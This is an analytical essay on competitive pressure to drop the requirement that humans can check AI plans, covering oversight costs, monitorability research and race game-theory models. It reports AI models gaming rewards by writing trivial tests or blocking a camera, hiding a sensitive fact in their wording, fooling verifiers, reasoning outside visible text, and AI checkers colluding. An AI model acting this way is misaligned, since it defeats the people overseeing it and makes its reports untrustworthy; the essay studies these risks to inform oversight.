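# Competitive pressure to stop requiring that humans can check AI strategies

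## What does it mean to limit an AI to strategies people can check?

A checkability requirement is a rule that an AI system may act only on plans whose likely effects a competent person can judge well enough to approve or refuse. The person may use any aids the rule allows, such as software tools or expert advice. An AI executor is a system that carries out someone's goal or command, and its principal is the person or organisation behind that command. A principal who adopts the rule loses time, pays for reviewers and extra computing, and gives up some plans that would have worked but that nobody could assess. Together, these make up the checking burden. A rival without the rule avoids this burden, and it is unclear whether firms, militaries and governments would keep the rule while competing with others who might not.

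The usual terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which sorts advanced AI systems into oracles, genies and sovereigns. An oracle only answers questions. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) points out that it can therefore influence the world only through its user. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own judgement, possibly in pursuit of very distant goals. Even an AI with an ordinary office job would count as a sovereign, as Katja Grace notes in *Superintelligence 15* (2014), a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter.

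An AI executor is closest to a genie, and Bostrom suggested that a genie could offer a preview, a description of what it is about to do. Arbital's encyclopaedia article *Task-directed AGI* describes a fuller version, in which the genie describes its plan and the probable consequences, people check them, the genie acts, and people look at the results before they ask for anything else. Bostrom also thought there was little difference between genies and sovereigns. For example, a genie told to "make this company profitable", with no further instructions, is effectively a sovereign. In practice, the difference depends on whether somebody who can refuse the plan gets to see it.

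Grace points out a weakness in previews. A conversation is too short to describe the whole future, so the genie has to summarise. If it has its principal's values slightly wrong and cannot tell where, the summary may well omit the detail that would have made the principal refuse. A preview helps most when the system can tell that some feature of the plan might matter but is unsure how the principal would judge it.

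### Before, during and after

The definition requires people to judge only a strategy's likely effects, since nobody can foresee them all, and to judge them well enough to make a decision, which takes far less than full understanding. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar view. It considers overseers effective if they have the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job. There may be much they don't know, as long as they know enough to reduce the risk. But their power must be real, so a stop button that doesn't work is not enough.

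People can check a plan before the executor acts, watch while it acts, or audit the results. Strictly, the requirement is for approval beforehand. Monitoring can replace approval if the work is slow enough for someone to step in and people can undo the steps already taken. An audit comes too late to stop the plan it examines, but the principal can learn from it what to refuse next time. A principal who took the rule seriously would want all three, because approval covers only the plan as described, and only monitoring or an audit can show whether the executor followed it.

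People who approve a long plan one stage at a time can miss a problem that depends on several stages together. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, studies reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score through behaviour its designers would not want. In multi-step reward hacking, at least two steps are necessary and none is sufficient alone, so a reviewer who judges each step separately can approve them all.

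Their remedy is the nearest thing in machine learning to a checkability requirement built into training. They picture a spotlight on the strategies that human experts can understand. Much oversight research tries to widen the spotlight, whereas MONA keeps the AI inside it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, the system learns to choose actions that maximise the present reward plus all later ones:

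r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts the future. A system trained this way can learn an opening move that pays only because of what comes afterwards, whether or not anyone else sees the point of it. Under MONA it maximises only two terms, the immediate reward and an overseer's score for how much the step seems to help later on:

r_immediate(t) + r_approval(t)

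The overseer gives that score without seeing how the step turned out. The foresight therefore comes from the overseer, and training doesn't reward schemes that make no sense to the overseer.

The same restriction also rules out excellent strategies that people can't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled top players, who recognized its brilliance only after the game. No overseer could have predicted its value. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss for future systems far more capable than people, but they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose dangers they considered limited.

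### Four hard cases

Sometimes a person cannot follow an AI's plan unaided, and a second AI explains it. This is the normal way to work in Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023), where some AI systems propose plans, others criticise them, people guide the process, and a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. The requirement that people can check the plan is still met if the explanation enables the person to judge it. It is met in a weaker form if the person has to take parts of the explanation on trust, as most of us do with a surveyor's report. If the person approves the plan because the second AI approved it, AI supervision of AI has replaced human checking. Catalini, Hui and Wu warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that this produces false confidence, since the two systems may share blind spots. A fair test of whether the person is still checking the plan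 is whether they would have noticed a bad explanation.

When a computer verifies a proof that no person understands, the computer's check also replaces human judgement, and it is often better. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's flawed proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years; a proof-checking program would have rejected it at once. People still have to read the statement that the computer proved, to see whether it is the one they wanted. In pure mathematics that is usually manageable. For software that runs a power station, the statement has to list everything the software must and must not do, because the proof doesn't cover anything missing from the list. Writing that list can take as much work as writing the software.

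When code passes its tests but nobody has read it, how well people have checked it depends on who wrote the tests. Farquhar and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, turn a plain-language problem into test cases and then write code to pass them. The model was rewarded for valid and correct tests, but the reward didn't measure how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same right answer, so that trivial code would pass. Its measured score rose while its performance on separate, high-quality tests stayed low. The MONA version had a lower measured score but did much better on the separate tests. Unread code therefore still meets a weakened form of the requirement if people wrote and understand the tests, since someone has judged how the program behaves in the cases tested, but very little of the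 requirement is left if the model that wrote the code also wrote the tests.

Approval within seconds is often a real check, even though it sounds like the plainest of the four failures. Catalini and colleagues observe that the first AI products to spread widely produced chat, images and short bursts of code, which a person can verify in seconds. A forty-page plan takes longer, and someone who glances at it and clicks "approve" has judged nothing. This is rubber-stamping, and it replaces the requirement with no other safeguard. Sterz and colleagues would describe such a reviewer as having power without knowledge. A dull job can take away self-control as well, as in their example of a person overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles whose mind cannot help wandering. They also describe automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's answer instead of looking for oneself. A log records careful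 and empty approvals in the same way, so an organisation can lose the requirement without ever deciding to drop it.

### Can people check a plan that would win?

Dropping the rule that people must be able to check an AI's plans brings an advantage only if some uncheckable plans work better than checkable ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the research institute MIRI, argued in his 2022 list *AGI Ruin* that no output of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) is both "humanly checkable" and pivotal, meaning powerful enough to save the world from dangerous AI. An AGI is a system at least as capable as people across most kinds of thinking.

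Yudkowsky argues that a pivotal act must be something people cannot already do. The AI's plan for it must therefore draw on facts about the world that people do not know, so they cannot work out all of its effects from what they know. An AI whose actions we could fully foresee would be weaker than us in that domain. Yudkowsky compares this to showing someone in the thirteenth century a correct and complete design for an air conditioner. They still could not see why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physics they have never learned. He does not expect AI checkers to help either, since two sufficiently capable systems could agree to approve each other's designs and share the gains.

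Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, called this claim probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He argued that in virtually every field of research and development, checking work is much easier than generating it. He also rejected the search for a single pivotal act, arguing that AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue what people intend) and convincing demonstrations of the risk. He thought AI systems would be useful for such work before they became catastrophically dangerous.

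Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree partly about what standard a check must meet. Yudkowsky asks that people understand all of a plan's effects, which they seldom do even for their own plans. His argument is somewhat weaker if they need to understand only the likely effects. The thirteenth-century owner could not explain the air conditioner but could switch it on and hold a hand in front of it, and people can check many designs they don't understand with similar trials. Trials don't help when a plan can be tried only once, on everybody, as is probably true of a decisive plan. Experience from research and development is also limited as evidence, because engineers who submit designs usually want them to work. Yudkowsky has in mind a hostile designer, and a flaw that the designer has taken trouble to hide is much harder to find. Christiano seems right about most of what a company or a ministry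 would ask of an AI, but the pessimistic view is more plausible for the few plans that would settle a contest outright.

If most useful work can be done with strategies people can check, a competitor that limits its AI to them gives up some advantage, and how much is an empirical question. It may lose altogether if the winning plan is one people can't check. Yudkowsky thinks the side that ran such a plan would cause a catastrophe and gain nothing, but a rival who doesn't believe him will consider only the possible gain.

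### What competition needs to erode the rule

A margin can be enough under certain conditions, one of which is that dropping the requirement for checkable strategies brings an advantage. Grace suspected that it would. Even if the burden of oversight is small compared with the catastrophes it prevents, it may be too great for well-overseen systems to compete with more autonomous ones, especially when oversight mostly guards against unlikely disasters. In the debate under Arbital's article, Christiano objected that a genie which needs a person for every medium- or long-term decision soon becomes impractical. If the person must consult other AI systems to decide, and those systems also need people, the human effort can grow exponentially.

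Competitive pressure also depends on rivals being free to drop the rule. If a law required all of them to follow it and they obeyed, each would bear the burden of the rule and none would gain an edge by avoiding it.

The last condition for erosion is that the harm comes late or falls on other people. A firm that suffered soon after it stopped checking would start again. Catalini and colleagues build their economic model around this condition. In the model, cheaper computing lowers the cost of automating a task, while human time limits how far the cost of verifying can fall, so the gap widens between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to verify. A firm benefits from deploying unverified systems in that gap because it keeps the gains while the risk spreads to everyone else. This result depends heavily on the assumption that verification stays tied to human hours. Better checking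 tools would narrow the gap, and Catalini and colleagues recommend investing in them.

*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models whether users would desert a careless supplier, using a village with two genies. One grants wishes in whatever way pleases the wisher, and the neighbours bear the harm. The other deliberates, asks questions and sometimes refuses, which spares the neighbours but annoys the wisher. The careful genie audits itself, so no villager approves its plans, but the commercial problem is the same. Villagers compare experiences and may switch. Where conditions favour the careful genie at all, it almost certainly takes over once its share of users passes a critical level. Below that level, the village drifts back to the pleasing one. The change also has to happen before the village's shared resources run out, so scattered grievances must add up to a recognisable pattern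 in time. The model generously assumes that villagers can tell when a wish has gone wrong, that they talk to each other, and that their collective memory of harm never fades. Even so, once the whole village has adopted the careful genie, nobody switches back, and any harm that surfaces only after that point stays locked in.

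## How much does the limit cost the one who keeps it?

The pressure to drop a checkability requirement depends on how much one loses by keeping it. Researchers have measured the delay, the labour, the extra computing and some of the lost performance, but in different settings and units, so their results can't be combined into a single percentage.

### Waiting for a person

Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude, published a study of its own workforce in October 2026. Its employees hand much of their work to agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person's input (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*). The study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), concludes that human attention has become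 the bottleneck for agent output.

Amdahl's law gives the most that a firm could gain by removing the wait. The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued in 1967, about machines with many processors, that speeding up one part of a job helps only as far as that part's share of the total time allows. If a part takes up a fraction p of the time and becomes s times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

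1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In a session of 100 minutes, the agent would work for 20 minutes and wait for 80.

| Change to the session | Minutes left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI's part ten times faster | 82 | 1.2 |
| AI's part takes no time at all | 80 | 1.25 |
| Wait cut in half | 60 | 1.7 |
| Wait removed | 20 | 5 |
| Wait removed and AI's part ten times faster | 2 | 50 |

A principal who still waits for a person's check therefore gains little from a faster model, while a rival who has dropped the check gets the full tenfold speedup. This puts the principal further behind as AI gets faster. The rival starts out 5 times faster and ends up 41 times faster (2 minutes against 82), although the check takes exactly as long as before.

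The fivefold figure is an upper bound, and checking probably slows the work a good deal less, because an agent also waits for its next instruction, for the answer to a question, or for someone to come back from lunch. Neely (2026) points out in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)* that if an agent's idle time is measured by the clock, a person going home for the night counts as a bottleneck. If people spent a quarter of the 80 minutes judging the agent's plans and results, dropping the check would save 20 minutes, a speed-up of 1.25 times.

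It is also unclear how much idle agents matter. Hochstein (2026) notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study does not cover whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Five sessions that each run a fifth of the time produce as much as one that never stops, provided one person can look after all five. Amdahl's law describes how soon a single job finishes, so the delay matters most when each step depends on the last and finishing first is very valuable.

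Removing the human check also exposes the other slow steps in the process. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026) reports timing a night in which Claude agents built features for his phone app. Another Claude session approved their plans, and two AI reviewers checked each change. The agents finished eleven features in 14.6 hours, one after another, but the model was working for only 26% of that time. The rest went to test runs, builds, checks in a phone simulator, other calls to software tools, and idle time. By Amdahl's law, a model ten times faster would have sped up the night by a factor of only 1.3. He then changed the process, which already had no human approving plans, and got twice as many features from the next run. This is one person's log of one night, but it suggests that a firm that drops human checks would often get much less than the fivefold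 gain.

How often the agent stops matters as much as how long each check takes. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, typically works for about 45 seconds at a stretch, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. If a person took three minutes to respond each time, an agent that stopped every 45 seconds would wait for 80% of the session, while one that stopped every 45 minutes would wait for about 6%. A principal can therefore cut the delay sharply by checking whole plans instead of single steps, but will have more to read each time.

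### Reading what the agents write

The reading load varies greatly with the kind of work. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long it would take to read everything one employee's agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives their results by department: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. The last figure exceeds the 168 hours in a week, and would require more than ten full-time readers for each employee.

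Reviewers don't have to read all of an agent's work, because the checkability requirement covers the strategy and not every line that carries it out. A reviewer who could judge the strategy from a twentieth of the text would need about 36 minutes a week in marketing and 21 hours in engineering, which is half a full-time job. The time needed for review therefore depends mostly on how far someone can condense the work without leaving out anything that would change the reviewer's mind.

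Firms already spend labour on directing and checking AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the share of Anthropic's interactive Claude sessions devoted to "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%. According to Neely, the rise took six months, and meta-work includes managing other agents, writing standing instructions, building monitors and checking output. Only some of this is the checking that the requirement covers, and a firm that dropped every human approval would still have to tell its agents what to do.

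Figures from other companies suggest that reviewers are already falling behind. *The Handoff Problem* (Brown, 2026) summarises a 2025 study of more than 10,000 developers by Faros AI, a software analytics company. On teams that used AI heavily, developers merged 98% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program), the average request was 154% bigger, and review time rose by 91%. Review time grew more slowly than even the size of the average request, so each line got less attention. Some of that may be harmless, since AI models write a lot of routine code that a reviewer can skim. Brown is more struck that Faros found no significant link between AI adoption and company-level improvement. If that is right, the companies that spent the least time reviewing each line were not visibly pulling ahead.

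A firm that pays experts to review an agent's work also gets a less independent opinion than it is paying for. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. Where more than one answer was reasonable, the researchers chose at random which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. Because the choice was random, the agent's better judgement cannot explain the agreement. Following the agent may do little damage when the options are all reasonable, but it means the review is not a fully independent check.

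### Computing

Checking takes less work if a person or another AI model can read how a system reached its answer. Many current models write out visible reasoning (a chain of thought) before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured how much this text reveals. In its 13 evaluations, which used 24 test environments, a second AI model, the monitor, tried to work out something about the first model's behaviour. In some tests, the researchers changed one thing in the model's surroundings and checked whether the monitor could tell from the reasoning why the behaviour had changed. In others, the monitor had to predict whether the model was cheating on a programming task.

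The score, g-mean squared, is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that gets 90% of both kinds of case right scores 0.81, and one that flags everything scores zero. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the reasoning did much better than one that saw only actions and final answers.

To find out what developers give up for this readability, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) used amounts of computing that varied a hundredfold. It then trained them all the same way in mathematics, science and programming, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A large model that reasoned briefly and a smaller one that reasoned at length could reach comparable scores on standard tests. The smaller model was easier to monitor, presumably because it had to do more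 of its reasoning in text. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for what a developer gives up by choosing the smaller model.

The tax arises because longer reasoning can outweigh the saving from a smaller model. As a rule of thumb, running a language model takes

computing ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the word fragments that it reads or writes. If a model with a tenth of the parameters has to write thirty times as many tokens to match the large one, it uses three times the computing. Those numbers are only an illustration. OpenAI drew the trade-off as a set of curves, so the tax has no single rate: it depends on how capable the system must be and how much monitorability its operator wants. For an operator who was going to spend the extra computing anyway, OpenAI describes the remaining sacrifice as a small loss of capability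 in return for far more monitorability.

This is encouraging, with some reservations. OpenAI trained each model only once, and its medium-sized model didn't fit the pattern of the others, perhaps by chance. The capability tests resembled the training tasks, so the results may differ on unfamiliar work. OpenAI also left out how long a user waits for an answer, which makes it harder to compare competitors, since a rival may care more about speed than about electricity costs.

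Asking follow-up questions is a cheaper way to get some of the same benefit. After models had answered, OpenAI's researchers asked them questions such as whether they had done anything "sketchy", and let the monitor read the new reasoning. Monitoring improved, especially where the original reasoning had been short. Most of the useful information was in the reasoning, not in the reply to the user. An operator can limit the extra cost by asking these questions only when an answer looks suspicious.

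### Accuracy and plans given up

A model that has to make sense to its checkers may also be worse at the task. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI measured this loss in an early experiment, reported in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained language models on grade-school mathematics problems. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, its solutions became harder to follow. People with limited time to check these solutions made nearly twice as many mistakes as they did on solutions from less heavily trained models.

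Their remedy was a training game between two models. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A much larger model played two roles. As the "helpful" prover, it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and as the "sneaky" prover, for wrong solutions that fooled it. After each round, the verifier trained on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones. Over repeated rounds, the helpful prover's solutions also became easier for people to judge, although no person took part in the training. The sneaky prover improved too, and people became worse at spotting its errors.

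The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correct answers, and Kirchner and colleagues called this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. They suggested that developers might avoid it by training one model to find the solution and another to put it into a form that people can check. Grade-school problems are trivial for today's models, so the size of the loss in 2024 is a poor guide to how much accuracy a company would lose now. The cause probably persists, because training for a score alone does not reward clarity.

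The experiments with MONA, which rewards only the steps that an overseer approves, suggest the opposite. Farquhar and colleagues ran two more besides the one in which a model wrote its own tests. In one, a language model reviewed loan applications in two stages and was supposed to leave a sensitive fact about the applicant out of its written account from the first stage. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to encode the fact in its wording, because that improved the score of the later decision. MONA removed this incentive because the outcome of the later stage could not affect the reward for the earlier one.

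The other experiment used a simple grid world in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. Its designers wanted one box in the hole, and a camera would end the game once it detected one there, but the agent earned reward for every box. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera's view with a box and then keep pushing boxes in. The MONA agent put in one box and stopped. In all three experiments, the restriction lowered the system's reward but improved the result people wanted.

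A firm that measured only the score would have judged MONA worse in each case. But the experiments favour MONA, because the researchers picked settings with a trick to be found and could supply an overseer who knew what a good step looked like. They did not test it on problems where the best strategy is honest but humans can't understand it, like AlphaGo's move against Lee Sedol. A competitor would worry most about losing strategies of this kind, and there is no good estimate of how large that loss would be. To measure it, someone would have to carry out plans that nobody could assess and see how much better they turned out.

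Another loss, less dramatic and easier to find, is in small optional tasks. In an internal study, Anthropic found that 27% of the work its employees did with Claude was work they would not otherwise have done, such as exploratory work and nice-to-have tools. Much of this is worth doing only because it takes little effort. If every such task needed a careful review, people would drop some of them, and nobody would count those among the plans that the rule had blocked.

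### Is the cost rising?

As machines get faster, waiting for people to check their work causes a longer delay relative to the machines' speed, because people read no faster than they used to. Wilmers and colleagues report that by August 2026, Anthropic's agents worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. More agent hours mean more output for the same people to judge.

The sacrifice involved in keeping reasoning visible is probably growing too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. Models can now solve harder problems without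 writing out their working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a report on the tests by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). For the models AISI had tested before, the limit was about 6 minutes.

Requiring written working adds more computing when a model doesn't need it, because the operator could otherwise let the model skip the text. The text may also be less informative, because the model can do more of its reasoning outside it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by researchers from several organisations, had already warned that this kind of monitoring might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

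In latent reasoning, a model works through intermediate steps in its internal numbers and never turns them into words. This is attractive because a token carries little information. Choosing one from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, whereas the internal state behind it consists of thousands of numbers. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) fed a model's internal state back into it as the next input. On a set of logic puzzles that required planning, the model got 97% right in about 14 steps, compared with 77.5% in about 49 steps with written reasoning. On grade-school mathematics it also needed about a third as many steps, but its accuracy was 34%, compared with 43% with written reasoning.

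In that experiment, latent reasoning saved roughly two thirds of the steps, and whether it helped or hurt accuracy depended on the task. The model was GPT-2, which was tiny and old even then. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) used a larger model, with 3.5 billion parameters, that runs the same internal block repeatedly before it produces a word. The model's results on reasoning tests kept improving until it was using as much computing as a model with 50 billion parameters, so the method gets more out of a small model but doesn't save computing. Neither result is strong evidence about the systems that companies now sell. If a threefold saving did hold for those systems, companies would be strongly tempted to use latent reasoning, which is why proposals for agreements between AI companies include limits on it.

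Some evidence suggests that developers can keep the tax low. OpenAI tracked monitorability through two of its large reinforcement learning runs and saw no meaningful decline, though it warned that much larger runs might differ. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a further training method that aims to keep information about a model's output in its visible reasoning, without anyone deciding in advance which misbehaviour the monitor will look for. The method substantially restored monitorability in models whose reasoning had become uninformative, for example because training had compressed it. It also improved the monitoring of models without this problem on three benchmarks. If this works at full scale, a developer could replace part of the tax on every answer with the cost of one extra training stage, which is much easier to afford when a product has hundreds of millions of users.

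### Would a system that only advises lose anyway?

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that safety through this kind of restraint would not last. His essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* considers a proposal to limit AI systems to informational work, such as prediction and classification, and have people approve and carry out every action. Branwen calls such a system a tool AI and one that acts on its own an agent AI. He gives two reasons why agent AIs would outcompete tool AIs.

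An AI agent that acts on its own has an economic advantage over a tool that only makes predictions, because it doesn't have to stop for a slow and expensive person. Whoever uses the agent will outcompete those who do stop. The agent should also become better at prediction, the task the tool was built for. The methods by which a system learns to choose actions in the world can also teach it which data to study, how long to think about a problem, when to consult a database or run a program, and even how to improve its own design.

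Branwen has largely been right about what people would build. The leading AI companies sell agents, and Anthropic's sixfold ratio of agent hours to human hours is what his argument would lead us to expect. The waiting time also supports his economic point, up to the ceiling of five, which rises as models get faster.

But his argument about intelligence applies much more strongly to a system that only advises than to an AI executor under a checkability requirement. The executor may do most of what Branwen lists before it needs approval. It can choose what to read, decide how long to think, write and run trial programs in a closed test environment, and then submit a plan. The requirement restricts what it does to the outside world afterwards. If the executor works for an hour, one 15-minute approval makes the job a quarter longer, while sixty one-minute approvals, one for every step, double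 it. Branwen's objection is therefore strong against approving every step but fairly weak against approving a single plan, unless the work consists mainly of acting on the world at high speed, as it does in automated trading.

Branwen's economic point also doesn't explain why the firms that should feel the most pressure have kept so much supervision. In Anthropic's internal study, most employees said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work to Claude, and that the rest involved active supervision and checking, especially when the stakes were high. They checked because the model made mistakes that would have been worse for them than the time lost to checking, not because a rule required it. That reason weakens as models improve, so the figure supports Branwen's opponents only while errors remain common. The handicap a firm can bear also depends on how close its rivals are.

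### Where checking pays for itself

Checking takes almost no effort when a person can see at a glance whether the work is right. Anthropic's engineers told its researchers that they preferred to hand over tasks whose correctness they could "relatively easily sniff-check". People choose to hand over work they can easily supervise and do the rest themselves, which partly explains why the measured burden of supervision is bearable. A competitor who wanted agents to do everything would need more effort, on average, to supervise each task.

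Elsewhere a check pays if the losses it prevents exceed its price:

q × d × L > c

Here q is the chance that the plan or action is harmful, d is the chance that the check catches the harm, L is the loss if a harmful plan or action goes ahead, and c is the cost of the check, including any delay and false alarms.

For small, frequent approvals, d can be very low. In a trial with 1,053 paid testers, users of Claude Code approved 97% of the permission requests it showed them, and human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. An automated check caught 89%. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), by the software company Unless, relays these figures from Anthropic. Although the paper says otherwise, Anthropic seems to have had a commercial reason to make human review look bad. It published the figures when it made the automatic mode its default, and a poor result for human approval was the best argument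 for doing so. Still, the gap is so wide that a tester with less stake in the result would probably find much of it too.

Suppose that one command in a thousand is dangerous and would do $10,000 of damage. At the rates in the trial, human approval prevents $1.36 of expected loss per command and the automated check prevents $8.90. If the reviewer costs $60 an hour, human approval pays for itself only if it takes less than about 80 seconds per command, and it adds even less if the automated check is already running. A principal who replaced human approval with the automated check would be safer and faster, but no person would judge those commands.

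The result is very different for a whole plan. If one plan in a hundred would lose the firm a million dollars and a careful reviewer catches half of the bad plans, each review prevents $5,000 of expected loss, enough to pay for 83 hours of the same reviewer's time. Neely recommends roughly this division of labour, with fewer requests for approval, a short list of actions that never go ahead automatically, and a second check by a different system.

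Agents' supervised work looks sound so far. A Korean summary of the Anthropic workforce study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), reports that engineers deleted or reversed code written by agents about as often as code written by people. Engineers chose whether to use agents, so those who did may have had more suitable work. People at Anthropic also still supervised much of the agents' code, which may partly explain the similar rates. A firm that stopped checking because of these results could see its own rate rise.

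## When does a race make dropping the limit the best reply?

Whether a firm can afford to keep checking its AI's plans depends on what its rivals do as well as on what checking costs. In game theory, a best reply is a choice that a player cannot improve on, given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, every competitor's choice is a best reply to the rest, so nobody gains by changing alone. If dropping the checkability requirement is the best reply to rivals who keep it, the requirement needs outside support to last, even if every competitor would prefer that all of them kept it. Several formal models describe when this happens. They cover safety precautions in general, and human checks are one costly kind.

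### What share of the race checking may cost

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest of these models. In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ. Each team then picks a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

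A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the AI research of 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. The teams are then all in the same position and choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Taking the win from a rival whose AI would have worked with probability s is worth s·e, so the team gains

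ε·s·e/μ

But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now riskier by ε. It therefore loses

ε/n

Teams keep cutting as long as the gain exceeds the loss. They stop when the two are equal, which gives

s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least en, the formula gives 1 or more, and every team takes full precautions. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams choose full safety. Five teams each choose a safety level of 2/5, or 0.4, and the winner causes a disaster with probability 0.6. Only the number of teams differs between the two cases. With five teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by taking a risk.

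The same result applies to checking if s is the amount of checking. Full checking lowers the score by one point, and capabilities spread over a range of μ points, so the condition μ ≥ en means that full checking survives if it lowers the score by at most 1/(en) of the capability range.

| Teams | Bitter rivals (e = 1) | Milder rivals (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 5 | 20% | 40% |
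| 10 | 10% | 20% |

These limits look generous mainly because the model assumes that a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster. Suppose instead that going without checks leads to disaster with probability h. The loss from a small cut shrinks to hε/n, and the limit becomes h/(en). Five bitter rivals who put the risk at 10% would keep full checking only if it used up no more than 2% of the range. A firm that puts the risk at 1% would give up full checking above 0.2%. Its cut then leaves the others further behind, which tends to make cutting more attractive to them too, so the least worried competitor has a large influence on how much checking the rest keep.

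Nobody has measured the capability range between real AI companies in units comparable with the delays and labour costs of checking. The formula is therefore more useful for showing the direction of each factor's effect than its size. Checking is safer when differences in skill matter more than the time checking takes, when there are few competitors, and when they can accept each other's success.

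### A lead pays for checking

The result changes if every team knows everyone's capability. The strongest team then always wins, and only the runner-up limits how careful it can be. Call the gap between them Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must go just below s − Δ, and its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets s(1 − e). It has no reason to overtake as long as

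s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which is the same as s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or full safety if its lead is at least e. If running every check lowers its score by k points instead of one, the leader runs them all when its lead is at least e × k. For example, if checking takes three months and the firm has a bitter rival (e = 1), the firm runs every check only if it is at least three months ahead, and runs none if the two are level.

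A company that is comfortably ahead may keep human checks for years and then drop them within weeks of a rival catching up, even if its values and the risk stay the same. This is a reason for caution about its good behaviour while it is ahead.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out a middle case, in which each team knows only its own capability x. Each team then chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the most risk. The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster for μ = 2 and e = 1.

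| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

This race is more dangerous when teams know their own capability or everyone's, because some teams then learn that they are weak or that a rival is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance was always safest, but which of the other two cases was more dangerous depended on enmity and on how much capability matters. The effect of the number of teams is also less simple than the first formula implies. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the danger, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

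### Many rounds instead of one

These teams choose once and then wait for the result. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds, in which developers choose to be safe or unsafe each time. A safe developer pays a cost and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one avoids the cost and moves v times as fast, but may suffer a setback that wipes out its earnings, with probability p if it is unsafe in every round. Developers share a small benefit in each round and compete for a large prize at the end. They tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning more.

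In a short race, the final prize outweighs everything earned on the way. Two safe developers share it. Two unsafe ones also share it, v times sooner, but each keeps its half only with probability 1 − p. Safety is therefore better for both when 1 > (1 − p)·v, or

p > 1 − 1/v

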